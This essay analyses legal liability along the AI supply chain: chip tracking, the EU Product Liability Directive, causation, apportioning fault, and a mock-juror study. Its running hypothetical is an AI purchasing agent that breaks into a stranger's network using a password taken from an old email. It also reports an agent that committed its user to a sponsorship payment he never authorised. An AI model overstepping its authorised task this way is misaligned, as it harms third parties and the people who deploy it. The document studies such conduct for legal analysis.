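The plaintiffs also haven't tied a particular radio to a particular attack, and a similar gap led to the first dismissal in Dallas. But if the allegations about data and updates are true, Ubiquiti can't simply say that it lost sight of its products when it sold them. The same would apply to a chip maker whose processors send data back to it. If courts follow *Garcia* in basing a duty on control, whether the chip maker owes one would depend partly on what its products allow it to do after the sale.

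### Location checks and remote controls in late 2026

Nvidia long resisted building controls into its chips. In August 2025 it wrote that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which it said would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*). It has since accepted a milder measure. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, which helps detect smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool verifies a processor's identity and location and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia also plans to inspect shipments after delivery, but it hasn't disclosed what will happen to customers that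 refuse to comply (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

In early December, Congress was close to requiring such checks. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff privately told him the opposite, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

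On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

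The effect on tort claims depends on the type of control.

| Control | What it would give the maker | Status in early December 2026 | Help to the purchasing agent's victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Knowledge of where a processor is | Nvidia requires it of foreign neoclouds, and Congress may soon require a form of tracking | Almost none, since the processors were where they belonged |
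| Inspection after delivery | Knowledge of whether the buyer still has the processors | Nvidia plans to do it | Almost none |
| Detection of large training runs | Knowledge that somebody is training a big model | Researchers have proposed it | Almost none, since an agent uses little computing power |
| Remote shut-off | Power to stop a processor | Nvidia publicly opposed it in 2025 | Possibly a lot, once the maker has received a warning |

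Location checks would matter more to the victims of smuggled chips. Suppose a maker's software shows that 500 processors it sold to a neocloud in Malaysia are now in a country under sanctions, where a criminal group is using them to attack hospitals. The maker tells the government, as the Act would require, but keeps selling to the neocloud for another six months. If the group then attacks hospitals using chips from those later sales, the hospitals could show that the maker had been warned about this particular buyer, which is much better evidence than general press reports about diversion. They could argue negligent entrustment, and the maker would have trouble explaining why it didn't at least pause its sales.

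However, this evidence is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification is unreliable and ineffective at scale. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, in which a researcher found a major flaw in 1994. A maker that relied in good faith on a false location report would have a reasonable defence.

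A chip maker that could shut off its chips remotely would be in roughly the position of a cloud company that has received a complaint, but with less precise control. One server might be working for 200 businesses, and the maker could stop the purchasing agent only by cutting off all 200. A careful maker would normally phone the cloud company instead, so even with a switch it might be liable only if the cloud company ignored the call. The switch could also lead to new claims. If criminals learned to operate it and turned off a hospital's computers, the hospital could argue that the switch made the chip defective. A chip maker that wants to limit its liability therefore has good reason not to build a switch unless a legislature requires one.

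Passing the Chip Security Act could also revive the argument about displacement in a different form. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let car makers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Supreme Court held that a state tort claim couldn't take away that choice. According to Newsroom America, the Chip Security Act as drafted in November would also have allowed several methods, including facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips themselves. A chip maker that relied on attestations could cite *Geier* if a victim said it should have used signals, but it would have to show that Congress meant to protect this choice, not merely to permit it. The Supreme Court drew that distinction in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), when it allowed a suit over a missing shoulder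 belt even though federal rules had let Mazda install only a lap belt.

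## Strict liability along the chain in the European Union

In the American cases, an AI supplier can often argue that it didn't sell a product or that it took reasonable care. Neither argument will help much against an injured consumer in Europe once the European Union's Product Liability Directive takes effect, because the directive covers software and doesn't require proof of carelessness.

As first published, the Directive applied only to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) changed that date to 8 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. This could soon affect hosted AI models, because their developers change them often.

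Suppose the purchasing agent's break-in happened in Europe. It cost the injured company $40 million and wiped a laptop that one of its employees owned. She used it for work and at home, and kept her family photos on it.

### Which victims and losses count

The company cannot claim, because only individuals can, but the employee can claim even though she never bought or used the agent. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses it privately. She could therefore claim for the laptop and the photos, but not for a list of clients stored with them. If she can restore the photos from a free backup, she may have no loss to claim for.

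Purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't by themselves trigger liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. A consumer whose AI agent sends her savings to a stranger would have no claim under it. The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that works on law reform, expects in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) that many typical AI harms, such as those from manipulation, will often fall outside the Directive. For AI agents, the exclusion of purely financial loss is the more serious gap.

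For the losses the Directive does cover, suppliers can't limit their liability to the victim by contract, and national legislatures can't cap it. The Directive also drops the old €500 threshold for property claims, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). An insurer that has compensated the employee can claim in her place.

### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large may legitimately expect. American plaintiffs usually have to describe a reasonable alternative design. The European Law Institute thinks the Directive lets a court look at how software behaves, without examining its code or asking how else the manufacturer could have written it. Lawyers disagree about whether judges may weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, and the EU's Court of Justice has not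 yet settled the question.

Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The test is easy to apply to the purchasing agent, because nobody expects such software to break into computers. It's much harder to apply to an app that checks photos of moles and misses one skin cancer in a hundred. The Institute stresses that causing damage doesn't automatically make a product defective, and that some errors in software are largely unavoidable. National courts will have to decide how many errors make a product defective.

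### Manufacturers, components and related services

A company that develops a product, or puts its own name on it, is a manufacturer. In the example, the manufacturer is the fine-tuner, which turned a general model into a purchasing agent. The employee can sue it for any defect in the agent, including one that came from a component the fine-tuner built in.

A component is anything, physical or not, that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. If a defective component made the agent defective, the component's maker is liable as well, as long as the fine-tuner installed the component or agreed to someone else installing it. Recommending a brand doesn't count as agreement. If a deployer adds an outside connector that the fine-tuner never approved, the fine-tuner isn't liable for it, but the connector's maker can still be liable if the connector is a product in its own right.

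The Directive does not cover services as such, except for a "related service", which is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. A connector that runs on its maker's servers would probably qualify, because the agent couldn't read email without it. The victim would then avoid the American dispute over whether the connector is a product.

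| Company | Likely position under the Directive | When it might have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | Manufacturer of the agent | The agent was defective, whatever the source of the defect |
| Developer of a hosted model | Component maker, or manufacturer if consumers use its chatbot directly | The model was defective and made the agent defective |
| Developer of a free open-weight model | Outside the scope if the release wasn't commercial, otherwise a component maker | The release was commercial and the model was defective |
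| Tool provider | Component maker, even if the tool runs online | The tool was defective and made the agent defective |
| Deployer | Outside the scope if it uses another company's agent, manufacturer if it built its own | It built a defective agent |
| Cloud compute provider | Probably outside the scope | A court treats its service as a component, and the service itself was unsafe |
| Chip maker | Manufacturer of the chip | The chip was faulty |

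The deployer's position follows from two Court of Justice rulings about hospitals. In 2011 the court held that a hospital wasn't liable under the old rules for a defective heated mattress that another company had made. But in *Veedfald* (2001) it applied those rules to a hospital operator that had made a defective fluid for its own use. The Institute thinks *Veedfald* could extend to a business that writes software for its own services, but isn't sure the court would agree when the software and the service are hard to separate.

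When a supplier is outside the EU, as many are, the victim can also sue the importer or an authorised representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU. A developer that sells directly to Europeans over the internet may have no importer. But the AI Act generally requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an EU representative, who could well count as an authorised representative under the Directive. A representative might be a small firm with little money. The German parliament has asked its government to consider requiring such firms to carry liability insurance, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

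### A hosted model that the agent calls over the internet

If the fine-tuner had built its agent on a hosted model instead of downloading one, it would be less clear whether the model was a product. The preamble treats software as a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, but it excludes ordinary services, and a hosted model has features of both.

The European Law Institute would distinguish products from services by asking who uses the software. A car buyer drives the car herself, while a taxi passenger buys only a journey. For software, the Institute looks at who chose it for the job, who decides when it runs, who enters the inputs and who checks the output. A consumer talking to a companion chatbot does all of this, so the chatbot is a product. When a hospital uses AI to look for cancer in a patient's tissue, the hospital is the user, so the AI's developer has supplied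 a product and the hospital has supplied a service. The Institute calls its test tentative because the Court of Justice will have the final word.

This distinction matters much less for a model inside somebody else's agent, because a component can be either software or a related service. A hosted model should therefore count as a component either way, as long as the agent's maker connected it.

The developer could reply that the preamble names providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and that the AI Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. This argument is fairly weak because the definition of a component covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible".

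The other reply is that a model only produces information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expected AI companies to rely on the *Krone* judgment, in which the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. Bertuzzi pointed out that *Krone* concerned a simpler product rather than a component.

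The Institute distinguishes information that software displays from information that it generates. If a user posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice and mistypes eight minutes as eight hours, the platform that shows the post isn't liable for the burns, but it can be liable if its own AI writes the faulty recipe. This distinction seems right, and it leaves the developer of an agent's model with little to argue, because the agent broke into a computer rather than giving anyone advice.

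### A free open-weight model

In the original example, the fine-tuner downloaded the model. If a university had released that model for research, the exemption for non-commercial open-source software would protect the university, but not the fine-tuner that built a commercial agent on it.

The outcome is less clear when a company gives a model away. The developer would argue that it charged nothing and that, under the preamble, putting open-source software in a public repository doesn't normally count as supplying it to the market. The employee would answer that a commercial activity can be free of charge. The preamble gives the example of products given away in a sponsoring campaign, and a developer may similarly release a model to attract customers to its paid hosting.

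She could also dispute that the model is open source. The preamble describes licences that let anyone run, study, change and share the software. Many open-weight licences prohibit certain uses, and developers often keep their training code and data private. She would have the better argument against a company that makes money from services built around its free model, but a weak one against a non-profit that sells nothing.

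### A cloud company that only rents computers

The cloud company would say that it provides a service. The employee could reply that the agent couldn't function without the rented servers, which comes close to the definition of a related service. Under the preamble, internet access isn't a related service because a manufacturer can't control it. Computing power is a similarly general utility, but a fine-tuner chooses its cloud company and signs a contract with it, while it has no say in its customers' internet connections. The employee's argument would be weaker if the deployer rented the servers, because the fine-tuner wouldn't have connected them.

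The answer doesn't affect liability for the break-in, because servers that run a program correctly aren't defective, even if the program causes serious harm. It would matter if poor separation between customers let an intruder tamper with the agent, because the cloud service itself would then have been unsafe.

### A chip that works as designed

A chip is a product, and it becomes a component when a manufacturer installs it in a server. But the processors in the example did what people expect of processors. A plaintiff might argue that they were defective because they lacked a remote shut-off, especially if a rival starts to sell chips with one, though under the Directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

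A chip security flaw like the one Trail of Bits disclosed in 2024 could count as a defect. A chip maker that can still update its chips' software could also be liable for failing to supply a fix. But that flaw exposed private conversations, and the Directive compensates people for lost or corrupted data, not for leaks.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The employee has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. She cannot know what happened inside the agent, so the European Union's Directive helps her in several ways.

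Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The court can also restrict who sees trade secrets.

The court must presume a defect if the defendant ignores the disclosure order, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction. Failing to keep records that safety law requires counts as breaking such a rule. The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan proposes for American courts, except that an American jury could reject the inference. As the Institute notes, this kind of inference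 works best when everyone can tell what the product should never do, as when a purchasing agent hacks a stranger's network.

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link. When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is at least likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and doesn't require the claimant to explain how the AI system works.

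The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, told Bertuzzi that the presumption for difficult cases is a "loose cannon", because nobody can predict how national courts will apply it. She expected it to matter most in the AI market.

A claimant may find it easier to use these rules against the maker of an AI application than against the developer of the underlying model. The AI Act imposes much stricter safety duties on high-risk applications than on most models, so the maker of such an application has more duties it could breach. Bertuzzi suggests that a developer might also face a presumption if it failed to tell its customers about a model's limitations. A court would first have to accept that the duty to inform customers is a safety requirement, which is more plausible for information about dangerous behaviour than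 for a copyright policy.

### The sound component and other defences

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect resulted from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The maker of a well-made connector could use this defence if the fine-tuner designed the agent to run with administrator access to everything. A company that built a payment tool without a spending cap because its customer ordered it that way could also use it.

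The result is close to the American component part doctrine, except that under the Directive the supplier has to prove its defence, whereas in the United States the plaintiff has to prove an exception. However, the Directive has no separate rule for a supplier that takes a large part in integrating a sound component. Such a supplier would probably be liable only if a court decided that it had helped to develop the agent itself and was therefore one of the agent's manufacturers.

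A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. An AI developer might argue that no test could have revealed a particular behaviour, but after the break-ins of 2026 it would struggle to argue this about hacking in general. If the developer can still update its model, the defence must hold for the whole period in which it keeps control. If researchers discover the flaw in March and the developer leaves the model unchanged until the break-in in June, the defence probably fails.

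Under the Directive, the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim full compensation even if a criminal helped cause the damage, for instance by exploiting the security hole that made the product defective. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, such as when she ignored an update that would have prevented the damage.

Finally, a company isn't liable for a product that it never put on the market or into use. This protects a developer whose model is stolen. It might also protect one that tests an unreleased model on American servers, even if the model escapes and damages a European's computer, because the Directive requires a first use in the EU. A victim would then have to bring a fault-based claim.

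### Which countries have passed their laws

Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and at least four have done so. Hungary was first, in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its Act on 27 October. In late summer, Reed Smith counted eleven other countries with drafts and found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The Dutch bill copies the Directive one-to-one, as Rijksoverheid's *Meer bescherming en rechtszekerheid bij schade door gebrekkige producten* (2026) explains. Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

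In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. But judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

Member states have little freedom to depart from the Directive. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) lists national differences, none of them specific to AI, but some would affect AI suppliers. Finland's draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects, so a developer could be liable there for behaviour that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden would also let claimants use the presumption for difficult cases without showing that their difficulties are "excessive". Reed Smith doubts that the Directive clearly permits this.

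Germany's change is probably the most useful to a victim facing a long supply chain. Its courts can order people who aren't defendants, including suppliers and software or service providers, to disclose evidence. The employee could sue only the fine-tuner and still ask for the cloud company's network records. A third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets. If it disobeys an order, it may face penalties, but the court won't presume a defect as a result. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, doubted at a parliamentary hearing in April that a national legislature had the power to add such a rule.

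The Directive doesn't bind the United Kingdom, apart from Northern Ireland. In October the UK's Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products too, but the government won't decide whether to legislate until after a final report in late 2027 (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026)).

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and national fault law

The company that lost $40 million still has no claim under any of these rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped it. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 amid wider concern about over-regulation, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

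The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for businesses and individuals to prove fault under national law, without making anyone strictly liable. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

The injured company would have gained only part of this. A purchasing agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule wouldn't have applied. The company could have used the presumption about causation only after showing that somebody was at fault, and only if the judge considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. A patient harmed by a high-risk medical system would have gained more, but can now use the similar evidence rules for defective products. The withdrawal therefore matters most to people and businesses whose losses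 the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover.

They have to rely on national law, which varies a good deal. The French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and this can include purely financial loss. The German code protects listed interests such as health and property, but generally covers purely financial loss only if the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim or deliberately caused the harm in an immoral way. The company would therefore have a better chance in Paris than in Munich, where it would have to stress any files that the agent destroyed. The Institute suggests that a breach of the AI Act could support a negligence claim, but details differ between countries. In the Netherlands, Dassen put forward a parliamentary motion in November on a legal framework for harm from AI models (Dassen, 2026, *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch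 kader voor de aansprakelijkheid*).

A cloud company's main risk in Europe is liability for fault, as it is in the United States. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosting companies from liability for information that they store for customers, unless they learn of illegal activity and don't act promptly. A cloud company that received proof of the break-in on Monday and did nothing until Friday would have trouble relying on this protection, even if a court accepted that a running agent was stored information. The injured company would still have to show that ignoring the warning was a fault under national law, and that acting sooner would have prevented some of the loss.

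## Proving cause and dividing the damages

European judges can sometimes presume that a defect caused the damage. In an American court, the company that lost $40 million would have to prove causation separately against every supplier it sued, even though the break-in may have involved software and machines from five or more companies. If it won against several of them, the jury would divide the fault, and state law would determine who bears the loss when one of them can't pay.

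### What a careful supplier would have prevented

Under the but-for test, a mistake is a cause in fact of a loss if the loss would not have happened without it, and several companies can meet this test for the same loss. Suppose the developer released the model despite signs that it hacked computers to finish tasks, the fine-tuner skipped its safety tests, the tool provider's installer asked for access to the whole mailbox, and the deployer let the agent work all night without supervision. If the break-in needed all four mistakes, each was a but-for cause of the entire $40 million loss. No company can escape liability by showing that the other three were careless too.

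The plaintiff only has to show that causation is more likely than not, so statistics can help. In the earlier example, the original model broke in 3 times in 1,000 test runs and the fine-tuned version 12 times. About nine of those 12 break-ins wouldn't have happened without the fine-tuning, which suggests a 75 percent chance that the fine-tuning caused the break-in at issue. If the fine-tuned version had broken in only five times, the chance would be 40 percent, and the claim might fail even though the fine-tuning had made the agent more dangerous. In suits over drugs and chemicals, many judges likewise look for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk.

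The plaintiff also has to show that proper care would have revealed the problem. An agent that breaks in during 12 of every 1,000 runs has about a 45 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 test runs, and about a 70 percent chance in 100. Skipping the tests therefore probably made a difference if a careful firm of this size would have run 100, but probably not if it would have run only 50.

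The developer could argue that the flaw in its model explains only a quarter of the risk. That may be wrong, because the fine-tuning may have amplified a tendency already in the original model, and removing that tendency beforehand might have prevented all 12 break-ins. To find out, the experts would have to correct the original model, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. This would be expensive, but probably worth it in a $40 million case.

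### Two causes that were each enough

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have done all the damage, because the damage would have happened even if one of the defendants had been careful. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire that the railway had allegedly started merged with another and burned the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's highest court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. The Restatement (Third) of Torts likewise treats each act that would have been enough on its own as a cause of the harm.

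A criminal could use an unsecured connector to make one copy of an AI purchasing agent wipe a database while a second, badly fine-tuned copy was deleting the same files on its own. Neither the tool provider nor the fine-tuner could use the other's carelessness as an excuse. But if the second copy had finished an hour before the criminal got in, the connector's flaw would have caused none of that loss, so the result could depend on the time stamps in the logs.

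Sometimes only one of two careless defendants caused the damage and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. A plaintiff could cite the case if a business ran two carelessly trained agents under one login and the log didn't show which agent had acted. The case is less useful against a developer, a tool provider and a deployer who made different mistakes at different times, because the court would have to work out what each mistake contributed.

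### Crimes, and steps that the agent chose

A thief's crime rarely excuses the maker of an unsecured connector, but an AI agent's own choices are harder to fit into proximate cause. A court can ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Yao (2026) accepts in *Acting with AI* that this test helps establish a duty of care but thinks it doesn't help a court divide fault among several companies.

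Yao proposes that courts read the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its authorised task. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised it to contact people, but not to commit him to such a payment.

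The purchasing agent's log might show a similar departure. The deployer authorised it to find suppliers and write to them, but it then took a password from an old email and logged in to a stranger's system. Yao compares an agent that drifts in this way to an employee who abandons the employer's business for an errand of his own, and would also apply strict product liability. That would move responsibility away from the deployer and towards the companies that shaped the agent's behaviour. The log would help less in deciding whether the fine-tuner or the developer was responsible, because it records what the agent did and not which round of training taught it to do so.

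### California's bar on blaming the AI

The bill that created California's Section 1714.46, as Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced it in January 2025, covered only a defendant that had "developed or used" the AI (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025). A fine-tuner that retrained someone else's model and sold it without running it might have argued that it had done neither. The legislature later added "modified", which removes that argument.

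The word less clearly covers a tool provider. The statute defines artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a connector that only relays messages doesn't do that. But if the connector also rewrites the agent's instructions, a plaintiff could argue that its maker modified the system.

Barring the defence that an AI acted autonomously may have little practical effect, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant that had succeeded with it. Its example of an attempt is Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a "separate legal entity" after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. The analysis also stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims.

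The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill to exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly allows evidence on all three. A fine-tuner can therefore still show that the original model already broke into systems, that the deployer gave the agent too much access, or that no reasonable company would have expected the break-in. It can't argue that the break-in was the agent's decision and so nobody's fault. Since the same evidence may support both permitted and forbidden arguments, judges will probably have to control what lawyers argue from the evidence more than what evidence they introduce.

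### Records that different companies hold

The injured company starts with almost none of the relevant evidence.

| Company | Records it may hold | What they could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Safety tests, earlier incidents, and traffic if it hosts the model | What it knew before release |
| Fine-tuner | Training data, later tests, a copy of the original model | Whether its training changed the behaviour |
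| Tool provider | The agent's requests and its permissions | Which commands went through, and when |
| Cloud company | Network traffic, customer details, complaints | When the break-in began and who warned it |
| Deployer | Instructions, settings, approvals | What it authorised |

An American plaintiff can subpoena documents even from companies it hasn't sued. The main danger is delay, because many companies delete logs automatically after a few weeks or months. The plaintiff's lawyer should immediately write to every company in the table, asking it to preserve what it has. If a company then destroys its logs to keep them out of the case, a federal judge can tell the jurors to assume that the logs were unfavourable to that company.

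Reading the logs is also difficult. Researchers have tried to automate the job, which they call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately caused a group of agents to fail, and reports that language models do this poorly when simply asked to. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), early attempts were often under 10 percent accurate on long logs, though newer methods do better, some of them by replaying the task repeatedly.

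Even a tool that always found the one decisive step in a log wouldn't settle who is liable, because tort law can hold several companies responsible for the same loss. The most serious mistake may also be missing from the log, such as a developer's decision months earlier not to run a test.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of which company holds each layer of an AI system, from the computing power to the records of the system's conduct. If a layer failed, a court could allocate liability to whoever controls it. Victims would have less to investigate, and small suppliers would find it harder to disappear. The register would help less when every layer worked as intended and the danger came from combining them, as when a capable model is given access to a mailbox that contains many passwords.

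Hilbert would shift the burden of proof instead. One of his models is the American law on cleaning up toxic waste sites, under which each contributing company owes its share unless it proves otherwise. He would also presume a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable type of harm, and require the company to show that it took adequate care. A legislature could adopt either idea, but the purchasing agent's victim can't rely on either one now.

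### Who pays when the fine-tuner can't

In this example, the injured company proves its case against four companies, the court allows it to recover the whole $40 million, and the cloud company and the chip maker aren't liable. The jury assigns 40 percent of the fault to the fine-tuner, 30 percent to the developer, 20 percent to the tool provider and 10 percent to the deployer. The fine-tuner can pay only $2 million of its $16 million share.

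Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the injured company recovers $26 million and bears the missing $14 million.

Joint and several liability lets the plaintiff collect the full $40 million from any one of the four companies, and it would probably choose the developer. The developer can then claim contributions from the others. The usual American approach spreads an insolvent company's shortfall over the solvent ones in proportion to their fault, according to a survey of cases and statutes by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), for instance, a California appeals court rejected an equal split of the shortfall, so solvent defendants with 10 and 40 percent of the fault bore 20 and 80 percent of the damages. Here the three solvent companies' shares are in the ratio 3:2:1, so they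 bear $7 million, $4.67 million and $2.33 million of the $14 million shortfall.

| Company | Fault | Own share | Pays under several liability | Finally pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | 40% | $16m | $2m | $2m |
| Developer | 30% | $12m | $12m | $19m |
| Tool provider | 20% | $8m | $8m | $12.67m |
| Deployer | 10% | $4m | $4m | $6.33m |
| Injured company recovers | | | $26m | $40m |

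The last column shows the result if every party pays its share. Until they do, the developer is out of pocket for up to $40 million and has to seek repayment from the tool provider and the deployer, which may dispute the claim for years or go bankrupt as well.

The amount recovered therefore depends heavily on which state's law applies. California keeps joint liability for economic losses, including this one, but makes each defendant liable only for its own share of non-economic harm such as pain and distress. Many states apply joint liability only to a defendant whose share of fault reaches a threshold, most often 50 or 51 percent. None of the four companies in the table is 50 percent at fault, so under that rule the injured company would get $26 million.

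Now suppose the jury blames the developer more, assigning it 55 percent of the fault, with 25 percent to the fine-tuner, 15 percent to the tool provider and 5 percent to the deployer. The fine-tuner owes $10 million but can still pay only $2 million, leaving a shortfall of $8 million. With a 50 percent threshold, only the developer is jointly liable. The table assumes the developer can't pass any of the shortfall to the companies below the threshold.

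| Company | Fault | Several liability | Joint liability from 50% | Joint and several liability for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | 25% | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| Developer | 55% | $22m | $30m | $27.87m |
| Tool provider | 15% | $6m | $6m | $7.6m |
| Deployer | 5% | $2m | $2m | $2.53m |
| Injured company recovers | | $32m | $40m | $40m |

A small change in the verdict can have a large effect near the threshold. If the jury moved six points from the developer to the fine-tuner, the developer would be at 49 percent and owe $19.6 million instead of $30 million, and the injured company would recover $10.4 million less.

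Courts sometimes add defendants' shares of fault together before applying a threshold. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court combined the two shares because an employer is responsible for its employees' carelessness, and the total of 64 percent put the employer above the state's 60 percent threshold.

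The injured company's own fault can also reduce or eliminate its damages. If it had ignored a warning to change its passwords and the jury assigned it 10 percent of the fault, most states would cut its damages to $36 million. In the few states that keep contributory negligence, it would get nothing.

### How mock jurors blamed an AI

These calculations depend on percentages that jurors choose, and jurors may want to blame the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign that blame when the AI can't bear it, in an online experiment with 199 American participants. Each participant judged two of four short cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company supplying it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person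 and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

In the first round, 36 percent of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one case. They did so in nearly 40 percent of answers about the manuscript and 37 percent of answers about the lost data, where the supplier had contributed to the harm, but much less often in the other two cases.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent, at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user rather than the supplier once the AI was removed. Some of this was rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, the victim or the user still gained in 27 percent of the answers. One participant began with 10 percent on the victim, 40 on the supplier, 35 on the user and 15 on the AI. After the AI was removed, the supplier's share fell to 30 percent, while the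 victim's rose to 25 and the user's to 45.

In the purchasing-agent example, the fine-tuner most resembles the study's supplier, and the deployer most resembles the study's user. If real jurors behave like the participants, they may assign some of the blame for the agent's conduct to the deployer or even the hacked company, although neither trained it. That would lower the shares of the companies that shaped the agent, and because of a threshold, even a modest change in shares could greatly reduce what the victim recovers.

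The study also tested whether people adjust their findings once they know the financial consequences. In a third round, the researchers explained either two gradual rules or one gradual rule and one with a sharp threshold, and a calculator showed what each verdict would pay. Only 10 of the 258 answers (3.9 percent) crossed a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) in the comparison group. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they raised the proportion of outcomes on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

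The few participants who raised the supplier's fault to 51 percent or more, the level at which joint liability began, rarely admitted why. One raised it from 10 percent to exactly 51 percent and justified the change by assuming that the supplier had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the case description contained no such promise.

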